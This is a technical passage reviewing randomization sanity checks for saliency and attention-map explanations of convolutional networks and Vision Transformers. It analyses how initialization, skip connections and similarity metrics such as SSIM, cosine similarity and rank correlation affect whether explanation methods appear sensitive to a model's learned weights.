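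Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections, intact up to layer 12, randomized the remaining layers with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps. The outline of a fish and the details of a face stayed visible in the maps, while a lake and a lawn still received little relevance. They got a similar pattern when they explained the activations at layer 12 without any classifier on top.

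Skip connections preserve more. If a random layer sits on one branch and a skip connection bypasses it, the output is approximately

f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x),

where only A depends on the random weights θ. In ResNet-34, the researchers randomized a single convolutional layer near the output. The scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. The part of the map that came through the skip connection was almost identical, while the part that came through the random layer changed a lot but contributed little. An explanation that changed completely would have misrepresented a network that still computed much the same thing.

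A ViT block has two skip connections, so the argument applies to ViTs too. It implies that rollout should retain some overlap during a cascade if the network carries old information past the random blocks. But rollout fixes the residual connection's share at one half, so the amount of overlap may be wrong.

The third argument concerns large activations. Take a neuron with two equally large groups of non-negative inputs, where every input in the first group is at least K times as large as any in the second. Draw the neuron's weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's contribution exceeds it is at most

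0.5 − arctan(K) / π.

For K = 10, this bound is about 3%. With nine times as many small inputs as large ones, it is only about 9%. Regions with strong activations therefore tend to dominate the output, and often the explanation, even when the layers above them are random.

This argument is weaker for ViTs. The attention and MLP layers in each block normalize every token before using it, so a patch can't dominate a random attention layer just because its token has a large norm. Large entries within a token can still outweigh small ones.

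### Randomizing from the input up

All three arguments rely on trained lower layers. As a partial remedy, Binder and colleagues suggested randomizing from the input up, which destroys those layers first. Hedström, Weber and colleagues compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

Randomizing a single layer at either end reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance, about 0.1%. However, the maps' SSIM fell faster when layers were randomized from the input up, and the differences between methods became smaller. Guided Backpropagation and a version of LRP that uses only positive contributions had seemed almost insensitive to the weights in the top-down test, but their maps changed much more in the bottom-up test. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

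Randomization can reduce a network's accuracy to chance while its lower layers still pick out the same fish as before, so accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the trained computation is left.

These results are for convolutional networks. In a ViT, the formulas already imply that the two orders test different things. A top-down cascade randomizes the classifier head first, while a bottom-up cascade starts with the patch embedding. After this first step, the same raw attention map could look insensitive in the top-down cascade and highly sensitive in the bottom-up one.

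### Why noisy maps score well

The second half of the criticism concerns the scores. For a window in two maps A and B,

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance and σ_AB the covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the possible range of the scores. For given means and variances, and as long as the covariance isn't negative, the size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. Independent noise has zero covariance, so it gets the best possible result. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalized maps.

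A method can benefit from noise even if its map is only partly noise. Suppose the map is a fixed picture plus noise, and randomizing the weights replaces the noise but leaves the picture unchanged. If picture and noise have equal variance, the correlation between the maps before and after randomization is 0.5. If the noise has nine times the variance of the picture, the correlation is 0.1. The noisier method would seem to pass easily, although the only interpretable part of its map does not depend on the weights.

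Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success in the 2018 tests, but the similarity score alone is not enough to determine how much.

### Two attempts to repair the test

Hedström and colleagues tried to remove the noise from the maps before comparing them. In their smooth version of the test, they add random noise to the image N times, compute a map for each noisy copy, and average the maps. They do this for the original and the randomized network, then compare the two averages. They tried N = 1, 20, 50 and 300, and recommend 50 because the results changed little beyond that.

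As expected, the gradient methods did worse after averaging, while Guided Backpropagation and the positive version of LRP barely changed. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so averaging removed only about a tenth of the gap. Either noise was a minor cause of the differences between methods, or averaging 50 maps doesn't remove most of the noise.

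Their second repair, the efficient version, doesn't compare the maps patch by patch. It sorts the scores of each map into B bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ(e) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The test then computes the relative change

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e),

where e is the original map and ê the map after full randomization. They used 100 bins. The idea is that an explanation of a random network should contain less information, so its entropy should rise and q should be positive. For example, if 90% of the scores start in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If they end up spread evenly over four bins, it is 1.39, and q is about 3.3.

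This version needs only two maps per image, and the order of randomization doesn't affect it. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomization moved every highlight from the bird to the sky and kept the same set of scores, q would be zero, as if nothing had changed. A large q also doesn't prove that the highlights moved.

The researchers applied the revised test to ten explanation methods and a random map, on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet and on a small network with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best across all the tasks. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods that had ranked above it in 2018. The random map ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy images) ranked even lower.

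They also measured the reliability of the tests. A reliable test should give stable results after small changes to the images or weights and different results after disruptive ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three versions of the test scored between 0.52 and 0.74 across 16 combinations of task and explanation methods. The original version never scored highest, but the difference was often negligible. In one VGG-16 comparison, the efficient, smooth and original versions scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650, with standard deviations of about 0.05.

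### What remains of the original test

None of these critics rejects the basic idea. Binder and colleagues agree that if a change in the weights alters the model's behaviour, the explanation should change too. They would use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods by the size of that effect.

The choice of task can also cause a method to fail the test. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed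 visibly from a random network's, so both methods passed. Yona and Greenfeld, too, say that their results don't challenge the principle behind the test.

A yes-or-no test needs a threshold, and counting any change at all as a pass sets it too low. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, and all ten passed because their explanations changed somewhat. Guided Backpropagation passed even though its X-ray maps in the 2018 tests looked the same for a trained and a random network.

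Full randomization is the most reliable part of the test. It leaves no trained weights, so any similarity that remains between the maps comes from the image, the architecture or the explanation method, not from lingering learned features. A low similarity is harder to interpret because noise can also cause it.

### Attention in an untrained ViT

Resetting a ViT's weights doesn't produce arbitrary attention patterns. With a common initialization, it produces attention that is nearly uniform.

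Take ViT-Base, where each token has D = 768 entries, and draw the query and key weights with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.02. After normalization, the entries of a token have mean zero and variance one. Each entry of a query or key is a sum of 768 products, so its variance is

Dσ² = 768 × 0.0004 = 0.307.

In a head with d = 64 dimensions, the dot product of a query and a key adds 64 products, each with variance 0.307². Dividing by √d = 8 gives the attention logit, the number that enters the softmax. Its standard deviation is

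√(64 × 0.307²) / 8 = 0.307.

The head size cancels, so the general result is Dσ². Patches with similar tokens have similar logits, which makes the differences between patches smaller than Dσ². The calculation therefore gives a high estimate for most images.

With 197 unrelated tokens, the largest attention weight in a head would be only about 2.2 times the average. The standard deviation of the weights in one head is about 31% of their mean, and averaging 12 independent heads reduces it to about 9%. A raw attention map from a random block is thus almost flat, with small random deviations.

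Other initializations give different results because the logits grow with the variance of the weights. These are the values for ViT-Base, assuming unrelated tokens and separate 768 × 768 matrices for queries and keys:

| Initialization | Variance of the weights | Standard deviation of the logits | Largest weight in a head, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal with standard deviation 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
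| PyTorch's default for linear layers | 1 / (3 × 768) | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Xavier | 1 / 768 | 1 | about 9 |
| He | 2 / 768 | 2 | about 33 |

Randomizing the weights with He initialization, as Binder and colleagues did for their convolutional networks, would produce attention maps with strong random peaks, while using a standard deviation of 0.02 would produce nearly flat ones. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) used Xavier initialization on a convolutional network. They suggest, as one possible explanation of their results, that randomization made the gradients noisier, and they also note that this behaviour depends on how the weights are randomized.

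Published maps of untrained ViTs match the calculation. For ViT-Tiny, which has 192 entries per token, the predicted deviation is only 0.08, and *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (Zheng, Li and Lucey, 2024) found little or no pattern in the maps from blocks 1, 6 and 12 of an untrained model.

*ConViT* (2021) describes the attention maps of an untrained DeiT, a ViT with a more data-efficient training procedure, as essentially random. This is compatible with nearly uniform attention, because a map with small random deviations from uniform looks uniform on a wide colour scale and random on a narrow one.

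Some initializations are designed to create attention patterns before training. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) describes one that imitates regularities in the weights of trained transformers. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, it made patches attend more to themselves. Their own method makes each head attend to a particular neighbour, as a simple convolutional filter would. If a tester resets such a model with its original initialization code, the "random" model may share attention patterns with the trained one that training did not produce.

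The initialization also affects how much a random block changes its tokens. With σ = 0.02, the attention half of a random ViT-Base block adds values of typical size at most 0.3 to a token's entries, and the MLP adds values of about 0.4. If the incoming entries have a typical size of 2, the tokens keep most of their content. Larger weights would overwrite more of it, so the strength of a cascade depends on the initialization as well as on the number of blocks reset.

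### Comparing maps that are nearly flat

Flat maps cause trouble for some similarity scores. Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products of two maps' scores by the lengths of the two maps, treated as vectors. Let the maps have means m₁ and m₂ and coefficients of variation c₁ and c₂. If they are uncorrelated, the average product is m₁m₂. The average squares are m₁²(1 + c₁²) and m₂²(1 + c₂²). The means cancel, which leaves

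cosine similarity = 1 / √((1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²)).

If two uncorrelated maps each have a standard deviation of 10% of their mean (c₁ = c₂ = 0.1), their cosine similarity is 0.99. For example, the maps (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of zero. Even perfectly opposite maps with this little variation would score 0.98.

A trained map usually varies more than a random one. If their coefficients of variation are 1 and 0.1, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of 0.70. A drop from 1 to 0.70 could therefore mean that the maps are unrelated, although 0.70 sounds like a substantial resemblance.

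Min–max scaling also exaggerates small differences, because it stretches each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In a random attention map, the 196 patch weights might range from 0.0037 to 0.0065 around an average of 0.0051. After scaling, they range from 0 to 1, and differences that were barely visible look as strong as those in a trained map. A viewer would see bright spots that seem to have moved, even though the randomized network gives all patches nearly equal weight.

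Binder and colleagues object to scaling by the maximum because a single extreme score then sets the scale for the entire map, and the maximum varies a lot from sample to sample. They divide by the root mean square of the scores instead, so flat maps stay flat.

The following values are calculated for two unrelated maps of 196 patches. The scores in each map are roughly normally distributed, with a coefficient of variation of 0.1. SSIM uses its standard constants for scores between 0 and 1.

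| Score | Original attention weights | After min–max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| SSIM | 0.999 | about 0.01 |
| Mean squared difference after dividing by the root mean square | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Pearson correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Top-10% overlap | 0.10 | 0.10 |

SSIM goes from near-perfect agreement to almost none because the variance of the original weights is tiny compared with the constant C₂. With the mean squared difference, noise doesn't always help a method. Unrelated noise gives a value near 2 for gradient maps with positive and negative scores, which counts as a strong change, but only 0.02 for flat attention maps, which counts as almost no change.

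Histogram entropy has the same weakness. If the 100 bins run from the map's minimum to its maximum, a flat noisy map fills many bins and has high entropy. If the bins run from 0 to 1, all of that map's weights fall into the first bin and the entropy is zero.

The verdict can also depend on what one compares. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats LRP as a probability distribution over paths from the output back to the input, and tests this on a trained ViT-B/16. After full randomization, the LRP maps still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, and a HOG correlation of 0.469. Yet the distance between the path distributions before and after randomization was about as large as between those of two random networks. The backward calculation had therefore changed much more than its projection onto the image. The paper doesn't dispute that the maps fail the check, which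 is what matters to someone who sees only the heatmap.

### What a sound ViT test should report

A tester should report results for randomizing the network from the output down, from the input up, and all at once. The first two show where a map's sensitivity comes from, and the third gives the clearest verdict. The tester should also list what was reset, including position vectors, the class token and normalization parameters, because trained position vectors alone could preserve a spatial pattern. The tester should explain the same class throughout.

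It helps to compare two resets, one that draws new weights from the model's usual initialization and one that shuffles the trained weights within each matrix. Shuffling destroys what the matrix has learned but keeps the size of its weights. For example, if trained query and key weights had a standard deviation of 0.04, shuffling them would give logits with a standard deviation of about 1.2, instead of 0.3 with the usual initialization, leaving the normalization parameters aside. The comparison shows whether a map changed because it lost learned structure or only because attention became flat. The coefficient of variation before and after each reset would show the flattening.

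Several random seeds are necessary, since one random network can be unusual. Testing 1,000 images with one seed doesn't solve this because all 1,000 maps come from the same random weights, even though the error bar over images may be tiny. The results should show the variation between seeds separately from the variation between images.

For attention maps, rank correlation and top-10% overlap are the safest main scores because rescaling doesn't affect them. They complement each other because rank correlation uses all the patches, including the many unimportant ones, while top-10% overlap covers only those a viewer is likely to notice. Methods that produce scores with meaningful signs also need a comparison that keeps the signs. Cosine similarity and SSIM are hard to interpret unless the tester states how the maps were scaled and what value unrelated maps would get.

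One baseline is the overlap expected by chance. For two random selections of 20 of 196 patches, it averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for a single image. Real maps can overlap more than this without sharing anything specific to the image, for instance because both favour the centre. A better baseline is the similarity between the trained network's map of one photograph and the random network's map of another. If the two networks' maps of the same photograph are more similar than these mismatched pairs, the image is contributing to the similarity.

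The test also needs an upper reference, which a tester can get by adding slight noise to the image, keeping the trained weights, and computing the map again. If the rank correlation between this map and the original is only 0.3, a correlation of zero after randomization is a drop from 0.3 rather than from 1, and is much weaker evidence of whether the map depends on what the network has learned.

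## What happens to attention, rollout and gradient-weighted maps in side-by-side tests?

Few researchers have tested several explanation methods under the same randomization of the same ViT. Angelakis (2026) ran the most complete comparison, using the small medical classifier without a class token. It includes rollout, gradient-weighted rollout, a version of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, but not raw attention.

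### A two-block model and 28 images

The model cuts each image into the usual 196 patches, but it has only two blocks and about 250,000 weights, compared with 12 blocks and 86 million weights in ViT-Base. It also has no position vectors, so it has no information about where each patch was in the image. After each block, a small layer gives every patch a score for each class, and the model averages these scores over all patches. The final logit for each class is 0.25 times the first block's average plus 0.75 times the second's. Because the patch scores produce the logit directly, Angelakis rescales them with a softmax and uses them as a built-in explanation, called the intrinsic map.

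Angelakis computes rollout maps by averaging the rows of all patches, instead of reading a class-token row, to match the model's pooling. Grad-CAM uses the final patch tokens, which have gradients because every patch contributes to the average. Using those tokens in a standard ViT would give a blank map. The comparison also includes RISE, which hides random parts of the image and gives high scores to patches that tend to be visible when the class score is high.

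Angelakis trained the models from scratch on seven datasets, including blood cells, chest X-rays and abdominal CT scans, with only 50 training images per class. The randomization check replaced all the weights at once and compared the maps from before and after for four images per dataset, or 28 images per method. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical.

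| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
| Grad-CAM on patch tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Intrinsic map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
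| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

Two unrelated maps would share about two of their 20 highest-scoring patches by chance. After randomization, the rollout maps still shared about five with the originals, Integrated Gradients four or five, and gradient-weighted rollout about three. RISE and the intrinsic map shared about two, the chance level.

Angelakis also compared 3,600 pairs of intrinsic maps from before and after converting the trained models to 8-bit arithmetic, which rounds their weights slightly. The rank correlation was 0.994 and the top-10% overlap was 0.97, which gives an upper reference for the intrinsic map's scores after randomization. Because the map is stable under small changes to the weights, instability alone does not explain its collapse after randomization.

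### The ranking of methods reverses with the measure

By cosine similarity, Integrated Gradients changed the most and gradient-weighted rollout didn't change. By rank correlation or top-10% overlap, gradient-weighted rollout changed more than Integrated Gradients, and ordinary rollout changed the least of the six methods.

Ordering the methods from most to least changed by cosine similarity gives nearly the reverse of the order by rank correlation or by top-10% overlap. The cosine order has a rank correlation of −0.77 with each of the other two.

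In an appendix, Angelakis describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all four measures, but the table supports this only for cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence. On the other two, Integrated Gradients comes fifth out of six. A strongly negative rank correlation is arguably also a sign that two maps are related. If the methods were ranked by the correlation's distance from zero instead, Integrated Gradients would come third, behind Grad-CAM and RISE.

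The main text is more careful. It cites only the two favorable measures for Integrated Gradients and warns that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores. But Jensen–Shannon divergence has much the same problem. It compares how the total score of each map is distributed over the patches, so it is close to zero for any two nearly flat maps.

Differences in contrast alone could explain the gap between Integrated Gradients and rollout on cosine similarity. A flat map has a cosine similarity of 0.63 with a map whose standard deviation is 1.24 times its mean, and 0.86 with a map whose standard deviation is 0.59 times its mean. If randomization flattened both methods' maps, it would produce these similarities even if neither map kept any of its original ranking.

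Integrated Gradients has an overlap of 0.225, which fits the earlier argument that multiplying by the input preserves some of the image's shape. That argument can't explain rollout's even higher overlap, because rollout doesn't multiply by the input.

### Why the gradient-weighted map hardly varies

If two maps with unrelated rankings have a cosine similarity that rounds to 1.000, the scores within each map vary by no more than about 3% of the mean.

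The missing class token is a likely explanation. In a standard ViT, the identity matrix in gradient-weighted rollout adds nothing to the visible map. But if one averages the rows of all patches, the matrix adds the same constant to every patch.

The part that varies is much smaller. For the last block, summing column j over all rows gives roughly

1 + sⱼ / 196,

where the 1 comes from the identity matrix and sⱼ is the typical effect of patch j's value vector on another patch's class score. The model averages over 196 patches, which divides each gradient by 196. Each attention weight is also about 1/196, and adding up 196 rows cancels one of these two factors. If sⱼ is around 1, the scores vary by only about half a percent. This assumes that Angelakis kept the identity matrix, which would account for the observed values.

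Adding a constant to a map doesn't change its ranking, so the rank correlation of −0.130 and the overlap of 0.141 are still meaningful. They suggest that the map is faint but its ranking depends on the weights. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the map would seem not to depend on the weights.

Ordinary rollout has a similar constant. With two blocks and the usual equal split between attention and identity, a quarter of each patch's average score comes from the identity matrix and is the same in every network. This raises the cosine similarity between a trained and a random network's maps, but it can't explain why the maps share top patches.

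### Gradient-weighted rollout also does well when patches disappear

Angelakis also used deletion and insertion tests to check whether the highlighted patches matter to the prediction, with 1,200 explanations per method. Deletion removes the highest-scoring patches first and averages the class score as patches are removed, so lower is better. Insertion adds patches in the same order, so higher is better.

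SaCo, a measure from *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024), groups patches by score and checks whether higher-scoring groups affect the prediction more. The last column gives the rank correlation with occlusion, which hides one patch at a time and records how much the class score falls.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | SaCo (higher is better) | Correlation with occlusion |
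|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.279 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Attention rollout | 0.302 | 0.384 | 0.304 | 0.047 |
| Occlusion | 0.302 | 0.409 | 0.602 | 1 by definition |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.388 | 0.220 | 0.036 |
| Intrinsic map | 0.339 | 0.364 | 0.207 | 0.108 |
| Grad-CAM on patch tokens | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.188 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.356 | 0.385 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
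| Random scores | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Gradient-weighted rollout beats every other method on deletion and insertion, and only occlusion beats it on SaCo. Angelakis treats these results with caution because the map's cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence hardly changed after randomization. This is a poor reason for caution, because adding a constant to the whole map can change both of those measures without affecting the test results. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the patches, and SaCo uses only differences between scores. On measures that reflect patch order, gradient-weighted rollout changed more after randomization than ordinary rollout, Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients.

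Two results are better reasons to be cautious. Even the leading method has a correlation of only 0.196 with occlusion, so the two often identify different patches as important. Random scores also beat both Grad-CAM and the intrinsic map on insertion, which suggests insertion is a weak test of these models.

The result of a deletion test can also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Jia and colleagues compared rollout on a ViT-Tiny with Grad-CAM on three other networks, using images of semiconductor wafers. When they replaced the pixels with zeros, rollout had a deletion score of 0.211 and Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they used a blurred image instead, the order of the networks reversed.

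RISE did very well in their test, with a deletion score of about 0.1, but in the test by Angelakis it was barely better than random scores, probably because Angelakis used only 128 random masks to score 196 patches. With fewer masks than patches, much of the map is sampling noise. A noisy ViT map can still look good in a randomization check. RISE had the lowest overlap after randomization, 0.096, so a tester who looked only at top patches would rank it as the method most sensitive to the weights.

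### Partial randomization of pretrained ViTs

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* reports results for much larger models. Mateusz Cedro and Marcin Chlebus fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 and a pretrained ViT-L/16, which has about 300 million weights, on greyscale pet photographs. They then tested five explanation methods in two ways, using 32 images for each of three seeds.

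The weight test reset ten random layers, and its score is again one minus the absolute correlation. The pixel-shuffling test kept the trained weights and measured the Euclidean distance between the maps for the original and shuffled images.

| Method | Weight test, ViT-B/16 | Weight test, ViT-L/16 | Pixel shuffling, ViT-B/16 | Pixel shuffling, ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.832 | 0.785 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
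| Integrated Gradients | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.693 | 0.571 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Feature permutation | 0.929 | 0.880 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

GradientSHAP is similar to Integrated Gradients but uses random baselines and adds noise to the image. Feature permutation swaps a patch between the images in a batch and measures how much the model's performance changes.

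The near-zero values for Grad-CAM come from the pixel-shuffling test, so the 0.000 is not evidence that Grad-CAM ignores a ViT's weights. In the weight test, its maps changed substantially, with an average absolute correlation with the original maps of only 0.31 for ViT-B/16 and 0.43 for ViT-L/16.

Even for pixel shuffling, a distance of 0.000 doesn't necessarily mean that the map stayed the same. Euclidean distance scales with the scores, so dividing every score by 100 also divides the distance by 100. Correlation isn't affected by this scaling, which is why Grad-CAM could show a large change in one test and almost none in the other.

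The scores may be small because of the choice of layer. The scaling study takes Grad-CAM's features from a normalization step after the last self-attention, where the patch tokens have no gradient if the classifier reads only the class token. In that case, its maps would be blank if it averaged gradients over the patches alone, and very faint if it included the class token, because the average would contain one nonzero gradient and 196 zeros. The weight-test scores suggest that at least some of the maps were not blank, but the maps still showed patch tokens that the classifier no longer used.

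This "Grad-CAM" therefore differs from the one Angelakis tested, where the final patch tokens do affect the prediction. Wall and colleagues found several papers that used the name for a third kind of map, which multiplies gradients directly with attention weights and is really a form of gradient-weighted attention.

In the weight test, Grad-CAM changed the least of the five methods in all eight networks, six of which were convolutional. This may be partly because its maps are coarse. Two unrelated maps of 196 independent patches have an average absolute correlation of about 0.06, and the average is higher for smooth maps. The best expected score is therefore below 1, and it is lower for a smooth Grad-CAM map than for a noisy gradient map.

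Randomness in a method increases the measured change between maps. GradientSHAP changed more than Integrated Gradients in all eight networks, possibly because its maps vary somewhat from run to run. Computing each map twice with the same weights would have shown how much of the change comes from this variation.

The convolutional networks included a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Its maps changed more than those of the pretrained ViT-B/16 for all five methods, with scores from 0.904 to 0.998. This doesn't show that explanations of ViTs depend less on learned weights, because ten layers are a different share of each network and the two models were pretrained on different data.

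### No numbers for raw attention

Neither comparison tested raw attention, rollout on a pretrained ViT, or ordinary gradient-weighted attention in a model with a class token. The formulas for these maps show what they depend on more clearly than the experimental evidence does.

Other studies compare explanation methods on ViTs more broadly. *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant and colleagues, 2023) includes randomization among its criteria, along with faithfulness, complexity and robustness. The 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues tests rollout on a pretrained ViT-B/16 but does not include a randomization test.

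Their results make rollout worth testing this way. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, its maps changed less under small changes to the image than those of any other method they applied to the ViT. But its highest-scoring point fell inside the box around the object only 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point. Maps that were nearly the same for every photograph would produce this combination, and so would maps that responded to the image but highlighted the wrong places. Only the weight-randomization test would show whether either pattern depends on training.

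*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* describes a useful test design. The researchers keep three pretrained transformers frozen and train only linear classifier heads. They randomize the head in a test on 24 images, and randomize the transformer block by block in a test on 12 images. They test two kinds of map. One multiplies gradients by activations at the input of the last block, and the other uses the method from *LeGrad*, which takes gradients with respect to attention weights.

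They compare each correlation with two references. The upper reference is the agreement between maps from two halves of their 25 classifier heads, and the lower one is the agreement with the map of a different image from the same class. A tester could use the lower reference to check whether the five top patches that rollout shared in Angelakis's test were specific to the image.

Raw attention would be an informative control in this design, because its maps can't depend on the classifier heads. Other papers, such as *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) and *AgroXAI*, randomize a transformer to check a single explanation method, so they can't show how different methods compare.

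### Sample size, model size and the choice of layers

In the test by Angelakis, none of the six methods kept anything close to its original ranking of the patches. The test's 28 images are enough to show this, but too few to rank the methods by how much they changed. The table gives only averages, and the results for individual images could vary a lot.

Suppose half of an image is plain background. Since the model has no position vectors, the trained and random networks each give identical patches identical rollout scores. If both networks score the background below the rest of the image and rank the remaining patches independently, the rank correlation is 0.86, but it is −0.86 if the random network instead scores the background above the rest.

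If each outcome is equally likely and the 28 images are independent, the average rank correlation has a standard deviation of 0.16. The values for rollout (0.158) and the intrinsic map (−0.163) are about that large in magnitude. If the four images from each dataset share a random network and all flip together, the standard deviation is 0.32. Few images have a background this uniform, but the example shows why a difference of 0.1 between two methods means little here. Using more random networks would help, and they take little compute because they don't need training.

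The model's size and training also matter. With 50 images per class, the two-class models were updated only about 160 times. At Angelakis's learning rate, those updates could move each weight by at most about 0.016. Under PyTorch's default initialization, a typical weight in a layer with 128 inputs starts at about 0.05, so the trained networks may still have much in common with random ones.

Some of them also learned little. On the retinal scans, the classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.27 over four classes, where random guessing would give about 0.25. Its maps couldn't lose much learned structure because the network had hardly any. The results are therefore a poor guide to a 12-block ViT with position vectors, a class token and pretraining on millions of images.

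The scaling study used fully pretrained models, but it reset ten layers in each despite their different sizes, which limits what the comparison can show. If a "layer" means one weight matrix, ViT-B/16 has about 74 and ViT-L/16 about 146, so the reset affects 14% of the smaller model's layers and 7% of the larger one's. If it means a block, the shares are 83% and 42%. Either way, the larger model keeps a greater share of its trained layers, which could explain why its Grad-CAM maps changed less. With three seeds per model and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09, the difference could also be due to chance.

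Random selection also makes it hard to tell which weights a map depends on. Only five of the roughly 74 matrices in ViT-B/16 have no effect on raw attention, so any selection of ten would include at least five that can change the map. Only about one selection in seven would include the classification head, so such a test would usually miss the clearest predicted difference between raw attention and gradient-weighted maps.

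## What do the checks published with new explanation methods add?

Many papers that propose a new explanation method for ViTs include a short randomization check of it. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (Liao, Gao and Zhang, 2025) checks a map built from attention weights and values. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie) checks its own model, HiT, a transformer whose predictions split into contributions from image patches. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) checks a small network trained to produce maps for an existing classifier.

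| Method | Weights reset | Images | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map | Attention layers of DeiT-small, in four stages | A few examples | Pictures |
| HiT | Layer by layer, from output to input | Not stated | Rank and Pearson correlations, pictures |
| T-TAME, classifier | ViT-B/16, from output to input | 1 | Pictures |
| T-TAME, explainer | T-TAME's own trained network, in steps | 1 | Pictures |

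None of these checks includes a rival method or a chance level, and none of the three papers reports a label randomization test.

### The Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map

In each block, the class token's attention output is a sum over tokens of attention weight times value. The Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map (DAAM) keeps the terms of this sum separate. Let cₖ be the gradient of the class score with respect to entry k of the sum. For one block, the map is

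map(j) = A[class, j] × (sum over k of cₖ⁺ vⱼ[k]),

where vⱼ is the value of patch j and the plus sign means that negative gradients become zero. The final map adds up the maps from all blocks.

Without the plus sign, the expression in brackets would be the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weight. DAAM is therefore closely related to gradient-weighted attention, and its formula alone implies that it can depend on the values, the MLPs and the classifier head.

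The plus sign changes what the map means. Suppose a patch has attention 0.5 and value (1, 2), and the gradients are (1, −1). The patch lowers the class score, since 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5. Because of the plus sign, DAAM drops the negative second term and gives the patch a score of +0.5. A randomization check can't detect this problem, because the map depends on the weights with or without the plus sign.

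Liao and colleagues reset the linear layers inside DeiT-small's attention modules and show that the DAAM maps break up. They conclude that DAAM is sensitive to the model's parameters, and the result supports this for the weights they reset. With 384 entries per token, those layers hold 12 blocks × 4 matrices × 384² ≈ 7.1 million weights, about a third of the model. The MLPs, the position vectors and the classifier head keep their trained values throughout.

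The order of the cascade is unclear. Liao and colleagues start at the "top block" and list the stages as blocks 3, 6, 9 and 12, but elsewhere they call block 12 the output block. The stages reset 3, 6, 9 and 12 blocks if the cascade starts at the input, but 10, 7, 4 and 1 if it starts at the output, in which case the first two blocks always stay trained.

Another experiment in the same paper is more informative about the classifier head. Liao and colleagues took six photographs that DeiT-small had misclassified and made one map for the predicted class and another for the correct class. In one photograph, the highlight moved from a dog to a hatchet. Both maps come from the same image and network, and only the head's weights for the chosen class differ. Raw attention doesn't use those weights, so it would have given the same map for both classes.

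### HiT

In HiT, patches never exchange information through attention. Only the class token attends to them, and it skips the MLPs. Its final vector is therefore a sum of separate patch contributions, and the score of patch j is

score(j) = w · uⱼ,

where uⱼ is everything the patch has added to the class token across the blocks and w holds the classifier head's weights for the class. With the bias terms spread evenly over the patches, the scores add up to the logit.

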